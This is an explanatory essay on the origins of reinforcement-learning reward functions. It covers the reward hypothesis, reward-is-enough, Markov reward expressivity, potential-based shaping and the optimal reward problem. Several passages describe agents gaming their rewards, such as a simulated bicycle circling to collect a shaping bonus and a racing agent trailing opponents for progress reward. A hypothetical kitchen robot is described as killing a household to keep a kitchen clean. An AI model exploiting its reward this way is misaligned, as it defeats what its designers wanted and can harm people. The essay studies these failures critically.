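# Where reward functions come from, and whether agents can choose their own

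## What a reward function is and who might supply it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn by trial and error from a numerical score. The agent acts, receives a score, and changes its behaviour to collect more of the score over time. Engineers have used the method to teach programs to play backgammon and robots to walk, and psychologists and neuroscientists use much of the same mathematics to describe how animals learn.

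The score is the reward signal, and the rule that turns situations into scores is the reward function. Mathematically, the rule only has to return a number for each situation and keep those numbers within bounds. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes learning algorithms as "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", so the same algorithm can be used for a board game and a vat of bacteria. But anyone who wants to explain an animal's behaviour, or build a machine that keeps learning after its designers stop working on it, still has to ask where the reward function comes from and whether an agent could supply its own.

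### A robot that collects cans

The field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, introduces the basic vocabulary in a chapter called *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. One of its examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. The agent is only the part of the robot that makes the high-level decisions. The motors, gripper and battery count as part of its environment. At each step the agent observes a state, which in this example is the battery level, high or low. It then takes an action, which can be searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, going home to recharge. One step later it receives a reward and is in a new state. The whole reward function is +1 for each can, −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot, and 0 otherwise.

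A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, for instance "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". The next reward alone is a poor guide to how good a policy is, because a search that brings in cans now may leave the robot stranded later. So the agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with the later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

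return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a can collected on the next step counts as 1, a can on the step after that as 0.9, and a can on the eleventh step as about 0.35. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

The value function is the agent's estimate of the expected return from each state. The textbook leaves the robot's probabilities as symbols, but suppose that a successful search brings in two cans and a wait brings in one, that a search on a high battery drains it to low half the time, and that a search on a low battery drains it completely half the time. Under the policy "search when high, recharge when low", the true values are about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one, and no other policy does better.

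The robot does not start out with these numbers, but it can learn them by the method that Sutton and Barto describe in a later chapter, *Temporal-Difference Learning*. After every step, the robot computes a prediction error, δ, which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached, minus the value it had expected.

δ = r + γV(new state) − V(old state)

It then moves its old estimate by a fraction α of that error:

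V(old state) ← V(old state) + αδ

Suppose the robot estimates the value of a high battery at 10 and a low one at 8, and α is 0.1. It searches on a high battery, finds two cans and ends up with a low battery. The error is δ = 2 + 0.9 × 8 − 10 = −0.8, so the estimate for a high battery falls from 10 to 9.92. Two cans is normal for a search, and the error is negative because the battery ran down. Had the battery stayed high, the same two cans would have given an error of +1. The average error over the two cases is slightly positive, and over many steps such errors raise the estimates towards 13.8 and 12.4.

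The agent can learn before the final outcome is known. In the textbook's example, a driver expects to be home in 30 minutes, takes five minutes to reach the car, sees rain and now expects another 35. The driver can raise the original estimate by ten minutes while still in the car park. This prediction error is also the main link between the theory and the brain. *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* (Barto, Singh and Chentanez, 2004) takes as background the observation that the activity of dopamine cells in the monkey midbrain closely follows the prediction error during reward learning.

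The trained robot heads for its charger whenever the battery is low, because a full battery lets it collect more cans. An onlooker would say that the robot wants to recharge, even though recharging itself earns a reward of zero.

### Where the reward signal is computed

Singh and colleagues print two diagrams of the loop between agent and environment, both adapted from the 2004 paper. Each contains a critic, the component that turns states into reward signals. In outline they look like this:

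```
1. Critic outside the agent

   Environment              states, rewards -->   Agent
   (contains the critic)    <-- actions


2. Critic inside the organism

   External environment
        |  sensations                ^  actions
        v                            |
   +--------------------- "Organism" ---------------------+
   |  Internal environment   states, rewards -->   Agent  |
   |  (contains the critic)  <-- decisions                |
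   +------------------------------------------------------+
```

Singh and colleagues call the first picture "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate the theory to animals. An animal's nervous system produces the reward, for example through the dopamine system, whereas the picture suggests that rewards come from the outside world. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) borrows a distinction from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz. A reward is an object or event that an animal comes back for, while a reward signal is what reward neurons in the brain produce. Water produces a stronger signal in a thirsty animal than in one that has just drunk, and a memory can produce a signal with no object present.

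The first diagram is still accurate if "agent" means only the component that learns from reward. The rest of the body then belongs to the environment, and the critic is outside the agent. The diagram becomes misleading when a reader takes the box marked "Agent" for the whole animal or robot. The second diagram adds structure to the first without changing the mathematics.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, even if the agent knows exactly how it works. They therefore count the reward computation as external even when it happens in the agent's own brain or on its own chip, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to rewrite it at will. This assumption can fail for a machine with access to its own code.

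So the critic's location does not show who supplied it. All of a person's reward signals arise inside that person, yet nobody chose to find sugar pleasant.

### Food, sweetness and one café

The words "reward" and "goal" are often used for three different things: the standard for judging a reward function, the reward function itself, and whatever the trained agent ends up pursuing. The three are easy to tell apart in a person with a sweet tooth and a favourite café.

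The outer objective is the standard for judging a reward function. For an animal, it is evolutionary fitness, meaning reproductive success, and getting enough to eat served that objective for practically every ancestor. For a machine, it is what the designer wants done. In their simulations, Singh and colleagues formally separate the outer objective from the reward function. A fitness function scores the agent's whole history, while the reward function drives its learning from step to step. The agent doesn't need access to the fitness score.

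Sweetness is part of the human reward function. People evolved a liking for it because in ancestral environments it signalled energy-rich foods such as fruit and honey, according to the review *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis*. Artificial sweeteners provide the taste without the energy, and people still like it. Hamm, Laferrère and colleagues (2024), in *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation*, had volunteers suck a cherry drink through a straw and spit it out, so that nothing nourishing reached the stomach. When each sip took three more seconds of sucking than the one before, the normal-weight comparison group worked harder for the drink with aspartame than for the same drink without it.

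Sweetness is only part of the human reward function for food. Another review, *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, describes experiments in which glucose delivered straight to the gut taught rodents to prefer a flavour, with no sweet taste in the mouth. So calories seem to send a separate signal, at least in rodents. The example is only meant to show that some of what is rewarding can occur without what the reward was for.

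The person has learned to pursue the café. No gene codes for a liking for one particular doorway, and Barto explains why we wouldn't expect one to. Evolution can build in a response to features that stay the same over many generations, such as the taste of ripe fruit. The location of good cakes changes far too fast for that, so people have to learn it within their lifetimes. The prediction-error update is enough for this, because the doorway reliably comes before the cake and so its estimated value rises. Similarly, *Neural circuit dynamics of drug-context associative learning in the mouse hippocampus* reports that eight mice shifted their preference towards a compartment they had liked less after receiving sucrose there.

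If the person later stops liking cake, the café may still appeal to them. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) discusses an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill. Afterwards the rats still pressed a lever whose only effect was to show them the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself, and that learned values of this kind enter the reward function people and animals use when they plan.

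On a more modest reading, the value the rats had stored for the cue was out of date because they had not yet met the cue followed by the now nauseating sugar. Rigoli also notes that such learned incentives gradually stop motivating behaviour when the original reward keeps failing to appear. On either reading, the rats worked for something that no longer led to anything they liked. The two readings differ partly in vocabulary, and it is simplest to keep "reward function" for the rule that issues the reward signal and to call the liking for the café an acquired goal.

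So the chain from nourishment to reward to acquired goal can break at either link. Diet drinks provide the reward without the nourishment, and a customer who keeps going to the café after losing the taste for cake has a goal that has outlasted its reward.

A machine's reward function can also fail to express what its designer wants. An exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook describes a designer who gives a maze-running robot +1 for getting out and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement. The designer wanted a quick exit, but under that reward function an escape after ten thousand steps is worth as much as an escape after ten. A reward of −1 for every step in the maze makes faster escapes worth more.

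### Extrinsic, intrinsic and learned reward

Extrinsic reward defines the task that the designer wants done, like the +1 for a can. Intrinsic reward is given for events such as novelty or learning, which are not themselves the task. A can-collecting robot with a small bonus for entering rooms it has never visited would have both. Psychologists use the words a little differently, calling motivation extrinsic when someone does something to get a particular outcome and intrinsic when they do it because it is interesting or enjoyable.

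Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that every reward signal comes from inside the agent, and that most depend on conditions both inside and outside it. The signal from food, for example, depends on how full the animal is, and a curiosity signal depends on both what the world does and how well the agent could have predicted it. They therefore reject equating intrinsic with "comes from inside" and extrinsic with "comes from outside".

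Curiosity doesn't seem to be a habit that children learn because exploring has often led to food or comfort. That would make exploration a learned reward, which psychologists call a secondary reward. Like the café, a secondary reward reinforces behaviour because it has come before something already rewarding. But children start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have had much practice at connecting exploration with food or comfort. Barto adds that a secondary reward loses its force unless it continues to be paired with the original reward, whereas the chance to explore goes on motivating animals without that pairing. In Harlow's 1950 experiments, rhesus monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles for hours and were given nothing for it.

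Intrinsic reward is therefore primary reward, built in from the start like the reward of sweetness. It can also give rise to learned, or secondary, likings. For example, someone who goes to a café to see its new pictures each month, and not for the cake, has a secondary liking for the café that is based on curiosity.

There may be no sharp line between extrinsic and intrinsic reward in animals. Barto and his co-authors suggest a continuum in which eating contributes to reproductive success directly and obviously, while play contributes indirectly and less certainly. People tend to call a reward "intrinsic" when they cannot see how the behavior contributes. The line is easier to draw in an engineered system, because somebody has written down the task.

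### Five views and three questions

There are at least five views of where a reward function comes from, or ought to come from:

- A designer or the surrounding world supplies the reward, and intelligence consists of whatever abilities help an agent to maximise it.
- An outer search, such as evolution or a program that tries out candidates, finds the reward function under which a given agent does best by some further standard.
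- A few built-in drives, for instance to keep the body in balance or to learn new things, generate all the reward an agent needs.
- The agent chooses what to pursue, and choosing well is part of what it means to be intelligent.
- A reward is only evidence about what matters, and the agent should interpret it instead of simply maximising it.

These views differ on questions we can partly check. Can a system supply its own reward and still improve at anything besides earning that reward? Does an agent stop doing its task if it can affect its reward, for example by altering the reward function or its inputs? Can people steer which signals an agent learns to pursue?

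## The view that reward is given and intelligence serves it

In most reinforcement learning research, a designer writes the reward function before the agent starts learning, and the agent then learns whatever brings in more reward. People who take this as a general picture of intelligence rely on two claims that are easy to confuse. The reward hypothesis is that a reward can express any goal. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that an agent that maximises a single reward in a rich enough world will develop perception, memory, language and other abilities in the process.

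Sutton, the textbook's co-author, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that we can treat any goal or purpose as an attempt to make one number, added up over time, as large as possible on average. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) examine the hypothesis phrase by phrase in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They point out that if one also accepts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

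### Squirrels, kitchens and pebbles

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the stronger claim that intelligence and all its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". The paper treats a squirrel's brain as a system that receives sensations from the squirrel's body and sends it motor commands to keep hunger down. In a real wood, this takes perception to identify good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to choose where to hide them and memory to find them again. It also takes some social intelligence, because a squirrel that can bluff about its hiding places loses fewer nuts.

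Their other example is a kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness. The robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where they go. Language helps it predict future mess from what people say, and social intelligence helps it encourage young children to make less. Silver and colleagues think a single reward explains more than a separate objective for each ability would. If an animal recognises crocodiles to avoid being eaten, we know why it has the ability as well as what the ability does. The abilities also fit together from the start, because they all serve the same reward.

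The best evidence offered for this view is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had great trouble joining the parts. AlphaZero learned them together, and the same method then worked for chess. But Go is far simpler than a real environment such as a forest or a kitchen. Today's leading language models are not a clean test of the view either, because they learn from an enormous amount of human text before they receive any reward.

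Silver and colleagues claim that almost any reward will lead an agent to develop intelligence if the world is rich enough. They set aside the trivial claim that an agent will learn to identify objects or produce grammatical sentences if a designer rewards it for each one. Suppose instead that an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do really well, it may have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and perhaps found a corporation. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn all this, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

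Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that nothing forces the kitchen robot to be so considerate. It could also keep the kitchen clean permanently by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. Somebody has to tell it not to, and a more capable robot needs more of these instructions. It also can't learn a rule against killing by trial and error.

I don't think this refutes the claim about abilities, since getting rid of a household would take plenty of intelligence too.

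It shows that the choice of reward matters a great deal to anyone who lives in the house, even if it has little effect on whether the robot becomes intelligent.

### Tasks that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) ask whether a designer, Alice, can always find a reward function that conveys her task to Bob, a learner who only maximises reward. Alice can state her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions. She must use a Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current step. For each way of stating the task, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be captured by any such function.

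Their most instructive example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. Suppose a robot shuttles between rooms A and B and presses a red or a blue button on each visit. Alice doesn't mind which colour goes with which room as long as the two differ. Write a for the reward from a button in room A and b for the reward from a button in room B. If the robot starts in A, its return under each policy is a fixed multiple of the following:

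```
red in A, blue in B     a(red)  + γ b(blue)    acceptable
blue in A, red in B     a(blue) + γ b(red)     acceptable
red in both             a(red)  + γ b(red)     not acceptable
blue in both            a(blue) + γ b(blue)    not acceptable
```

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a(red) + a(blue) + γb(red) + γb(blue), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Whatever rewards Alice picks, the acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

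The difficulty is that the reward for pressing one button does not depend on the other. If the robot's state also included the last colour it pressed, Alice could give a reward of +1 for each change of colour. Bowling and colleagues credit a fix of this kind to later work by Abel and others. Rewards similarly fail to capture the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid when the state is only the robot's position.

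Such tasks are not rare, at least in small worlds. Abel and colleagues tested several settings, most of which had four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

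Based on this result, a set of McGill University lecture slides, also called *Reward is Enough*, describes finding the right reward as "surprisingly easy" under certain circumstances. Those circumstances are hard to meet because, as the full paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), acknowledges, Alice may not know the environment precisely or how Bob represents its states. She also has to specify which policies are acceptable, and doing so for a kitchen is most of the work.

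### What a goal has to be like

Bowling and colleagues start from the other end and ask which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. A Markov reward can express the preference exactly when it meets five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
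- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when a coin flip replaces each of them with the same C half the time, or with any other fixed chance.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step.

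The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and they are enough to give every history a utility, u. One could already call the change in utility at each step a "reward", but it might depend on the agent's entire past, which a limited agent could not keep in memory. The last condition removes that dependence and gives

u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history)

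This is the familiar return, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

The button task violates the last condition. Pressing blue is better than pressing red after a red press and worse after a blue one, but a factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink a difference, not reverse it.

Ordinary goals that include limits can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while its cars arrive, on average, no more than five minutes late. Plan A earns 100 a day and runs five minutes late. Plan B earns 200 but runs ten minutes late, which is over the limit, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip decides each day whether the cars follow the plan or stay in the garage, earning nothing and counting as zero minutes late. B then averages 100 a day and five minutes late, which is within the limit, while A averages only 50 a day, so applying the same coin flip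 to both plans makes the firm prefer B.

A cap on average lateness is a normal thing for a firm to want. A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that a rational firm would put a price on lateness and stick to it, but having to call this goal irrational seems a serious drawback of that reply. Completeness can also be disputed, since some people think that values such as justice and mercy can't be measured on a common scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals that leave out such incomparable values. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), a reply to Silver and colleagues by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, likewise objects to representing reward as a single number.

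### Hints that send an agent round in circles

A reward can express the task perfectly and still be very hard to learn from. An agent rewarded only when it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before it first gets there by luck. Designers therefore add extra rewards, such as a bonus for moving toward the goal, a practice called reward shaping.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried this with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), simplify the problem. The bicycle moves along a row of positions, each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns +2 and a move back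 still earns −1, so one step forward and one step back earn +1 in total. Without discounting, the agent can always earn more by making another round trip before it reaches the goal.

Designers can still make this mistake. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards written by language models, warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer attempts or delay finishing.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had worked out a safe form for the bonus by 1999, in the paper that Klassen's slides present, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. For a move from s to s′ the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

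F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row of positions, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1. A move forward still gets a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3, so a round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over T steps the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

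The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, leaving only the first and last terms. *TACO* (2026), which applies the idea to language models that use tools, sets the potential to zero at the end of an episode. If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

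Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer can rule this out only by knowing more about the environment.

### A safe hint can still be a bad one

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but how fast an agent learns that policy depends on the potential, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential for each state is its true value under the best policy. The agent then hardly needs to look beyond its next move. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice people use rough estimates such as the distance to the goal.

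Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, found that potential-based shaping often significantly impairs performance in the settings they investigated. Part of their explanation concerns policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly nudge the policy in the direction that seems to raise the return. They proved that shaping leaves the average nudge unchanged but can make individual nudges noisier. The cancellation above helps explain both results, because the bonuses from any state s onwards add up to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next. They therefore favour no action, but a badly chosen Φ can add a large, irrelevant number to each estimate of the return.

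*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that shaping in Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action in each state, amounts to starting from different initial values. Shaping therefore gives the agent a head start if those values are good guesses, but the agent has to unlearn them if they are bad.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates how misleading the next bonus can be for an agent crossing a grid that contains lava. The agent's potential is its negative distance from the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. The potential resets to zero when the episode ends, even if the agent ends it by stepping into the lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava therefore earns a bonus of 0.5, while the best step forward earns at most 0.12. Both routes earn the same total bonus over the whole episode, so only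 the task reward separates them. But an agent that has not yet learned what lies further ahead is guided mainly by the next bonus, which favors the lava.

Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews the theory in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and also finds that researchers have established when shaping preserves the best policy but know much less about when it makes a task easier to learn. The classical guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, whereas many current methods change the shaping reward during training.

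### What it takes to write a reward

Go needs no hints of this kind, but Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that its reward still took some design, even though it seems to come with the rules. Players don't always agree on when a game is over and who has won, so computer Go uses a special set of rules that gives every position a definite score.

Rewards for richer games take far more work to design. OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota, learned from a weighted sum of many signals in the game. People who knew Dota well chose the signals and weights at the start, partly by judgement and partly from results, and then adjusted them a handful of times. When the team tried rewarding the system only for winning and penalising it only for losing, training was about ten times slower and progress partly stalled in the middle.

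That comparison partly supports both sides. The system learned from wins and losses alone, as Silver and colleagues would expect. But a tenfold slowdown is expensive for a large training run, and many real tasks, unlike a game of Dota, don't end with a clear win or loss.

The reward function for Sony AI's Gran Turismo racing agent needed repeated revisions. Its designers rewarded progress around the track and penalised leaving it, hitting a wall or losing traction. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent, which earned plenty of progress reward without risking a collision, so the designers added a reward for passing other cars. They also wanted the agent to respect the sport's unwritten rules of fair driving, which are important and hard to specify. They reported spending "a lot of time" working out what to change.

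Mathewson calls this the reward problem and separates it from the usual problem of learning efficiently once a reward exists. Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if each new task needs this much human effort, but still expects people to remain the source of rewards and wants better ways of turning their judgements into numbers.

### Who says which number is the reward?

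Silver and colleagues formally define reward as a special observation that the environment emits at every step. A video game fits this definition because a programmer gave it a score. A kitchen emits no cleanliness score, and for their kitchen example they suggest occasional human inspection. As Mathewson puts it, "we do not program the world". A robot in a real house may receive readings from a camera, a thermometer and an electricity meter, but none of these is marked as the one to maximise.

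A defender can reply that the squirrel's hunger signal does come from the environment, because the body counts as part of it. This is consistent with the mathematics, but it doesn't explain why the squirrel's brain should learn from hunger and not, say, from the brightness of the sky. Silver and colleagues' answer for animals is evolution. Learning from an internal reward can serve reproductive success, and in a machine an internal reward can likewise serve the designer's goal. But then the reward is not simply given, because evolution or a designer has selected it for a further purpose.

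Another objection is that intelligent creatures choose their own goals. Silver and colleagues reply that choosing goals is already part of maximising a given reward. An animal's life is so varied that the animal can do well only by achieving many subgoals, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing, and by switching between them as circumstances change. The value function could produce such subgoals. The can-collecting robot, for example, treats recharging as a goal although recharging itself earns no reward. Similarly, a person may decide to study medicine because it leads to things they already find rewarding.

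The reply covers any goal that leads to more of the original reward. When the original reward is unknown, the reply becomes too easy, because one can always suppose that a person's choice was rewarding somehow. Glukhov makes this point about entrepreneurs, whose typical financial return is poor. One can add a sense of calling or personal fulfilment to their reward, but after enough additions nobody can tell what they are maximising. Silver and colleagues accept that any behaviour can be encoded by some reward, which is why they wanted a stronger claim.

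There is no such doubt about the can-collecting robot, because its designer wrote the reward down. The robot can acquire new subgoals, such as mapping the office or learning when people finish their drinks, as long as they lead to more cans. It has no reason to give up the goal of collecting cans. People who regard choosing ends as a skill in its own right think this view leaves out part of intelligence.

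## The view that the best reward is whatever serves a further goal

The designer of the can-collecting robot wanted cans and so rewarded the robot for collecting them. But the designer could have rewarded something else, such as visits to the kitchen, if that made the robot collect more cans. On this view, the outer objective defines success, and a reward function is a tool for achieving it. The best reward function is the one that makes a particular agent most successful.

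Singh and colleagues stated this as a search problem, now called the optimal reward problem. It has four ingredients:

- an agent A, with a learning algorithm but no reward function yet
- a set R of candidate reward functions
- a range of environments, with a probability for each
- a fitness function F, which gives a score to h, the history of the agent's whole lifetime

To test a candidate r, one builds it into the agent, draws an environment at random, lets the agent live and learn there, and scores the history. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average score over many such lifetimes:

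r* = the r in R that maximises the expected value of F(h)

The candidates normally include a fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness goes up. Because r* is by definition the best candidate, it can't do worse than this direct copy of the outer objective, but only experiments can show whether it does better.

Ackley and Littman anticipated this idea in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). According to Singh and colleagues, Ackley and Littman had aims similar to their own, but evolved secondary rewards directly and had no general theory of what makes a reward good.

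### An animal that must drink before it can eat

In the first experiment, called Hungry-Thirsty, a simulated animal lives on a 6 × 6 grid divided by walls into four connected rooms. Food is always in one corner and water in another, but the corners differ between environments. Eating keeps the animal from being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the animal can't eat while it is thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step.

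The candidate rewards could depend only on whether the animal was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning numbers to the four combinations. The animal learned by Q-learning, and each lifetime lasted 75,000 steps. This reward function won:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04 per step, from −0.01 to −0.05. The bottom row gives a fed animal more reward when it is thirsty, which looks odd, but an animal is rarely fed and thirsty at once, because that happens only if thirst returns just as it eats.

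Many candidates beat the best fitness-based reward, and every one of them penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than none. Some other candidates kept the animal free of thirst much more of the time, but rewarded this so heavily that it didn't eat often enough.

An animal rewarded only for eating could also learn to value water, as the robot learned to value its charger. With the thirst penalty built in, no animal has to learn this from scratch.

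The reward values also affect exploration. The animal's value estimates all start close to zero, so if ordinary steps give a slightly negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, and it explores. A reward that was positive for eating and zero otherwise did very badly, presumably because it lacked this effect. The best fitness-based reward could penalize hunger, so comparing against it is the fairer test of whether the thirst penalty helps.

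### Opening boxes before there is any food

The second experiment, Boxes, has the same grid with a box in each of two corners. A closed box contains prey. When the animal opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the animal has to eat during that step or the prey escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness.

Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In one, the boxes contained food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and there was no food at all in the first half, so nothing the animal did in that time could raise its fitness. A longer account of the experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives both winners in full:

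| State of the animal and the boxes | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both winners reward the animal for opening a box, whether or not it gets a meal. In the right-hand column the reward is only a smaller penalty, −0.01 instead of −0.05, but that was enough to get the animal to open boxes. It spent the foodless half of its life finding and opening them, and when food appeared it started eating at close to its full rate. An animal with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn then that boxes were worth opening.

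The winning reward also made the animal run back and forth between the boxes. An open box closes after ten steps on average, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter than that, so running yields more food than waiting. With the fitness-based reward, the animal mostly stayed beside one box.

In both experiments, the reward function contains what is the same in every environment, and the value function contains what is specific to one. Water always matters, but the animal has to learn which corner the water is in. Food is always inside boxes, but the boxes move between lifetimes. A taste for sugar differs from a liking for one café in the same way. The search produced this division even though nobody had specified it.

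The experimenters did help the search. They included the state of the boxes among the things a reward could depend on so that a candidate could encourage play, and they set the closing probability so that running between boxes would be worthwhile. The experiments therefore show that an interest in boxes can be worth having for its effect on fitness, but not how evolution would come up with one.

### Why an unlimited agent would gain nothing

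In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) claim that a reward different from the designer's goal helps only because the agent is limited. Part of their argument concerns an agent that always finds the best possible behaviour for whatever reward it has. If its reward is the designer's goal, it already achieves that goal as well as any agent could, so no other reward can do better.

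It is less obvious why a different reward should help. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) points out that an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others too.

One example is a simulated bird that can plan only a short way ahead. It lives on a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are corridors joined only at the left. A worm sits at the right end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the right end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see the worm, but it chooses each move by comparing plans of a fixed length.

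Suppose it looks three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away. Every three-step plan earns zero, so all plans tie and the bird moves at random. Now add a small reward for doing things it hasn't done lately:

recency reward = 1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that situation. An action it took on the previous step earns 0, and one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9. The plans no longer tie. The bird is drawn towards places it has neglected, and sooner or later the worm comes within three steps. A bird that looks eight steps ahead can find a plan that reaches the worm from anywhere on the grid, so the recency reward has nothing left to fix.

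Sorg and colleagues tested every planning depth from 0 to 9, searching for the best mix of worm reward and recency reward at each. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, and the reward made no difference. At depth 8 and above, no mix beat the plain worm reward. In between, the best mix helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

A bird's memory can also be limited. In the next experiment, the bird could plan with no limit on how far ahead it looked, but it could see the worm only when standing on it, and it kept no record of where it had already searched.

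| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.01 |
| Moving at random | 6 |
| Best mix of eating and recency | 75 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 115 |

The bird whose reward was the designer's own goal did far worse than one moving at random. Its model predicted worms wherever the bird had found them before, so it kept returning to the same place. The best mix of rewards weighted recency nearly seven times as heavily as eating.

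The potential-based bonuses that make shaping safe could not have helped this bird. They leave the best policy unchanged, and the bird was already following the policy that was best under its faulty model. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that a guarantee about the best policy is of limited use to an agent that can't reach that policy.

The remaining experiments changed the limitation again. In one, the bird's location sensor couldn't tell apart the two halves of a dark room. With the worm reward alone, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalised it for going where its predictions had been failing, so it took the longer route around the room. Its intake rose from 14 worms per 1,000 steps to 90, which is about the most it could get without going through the room.

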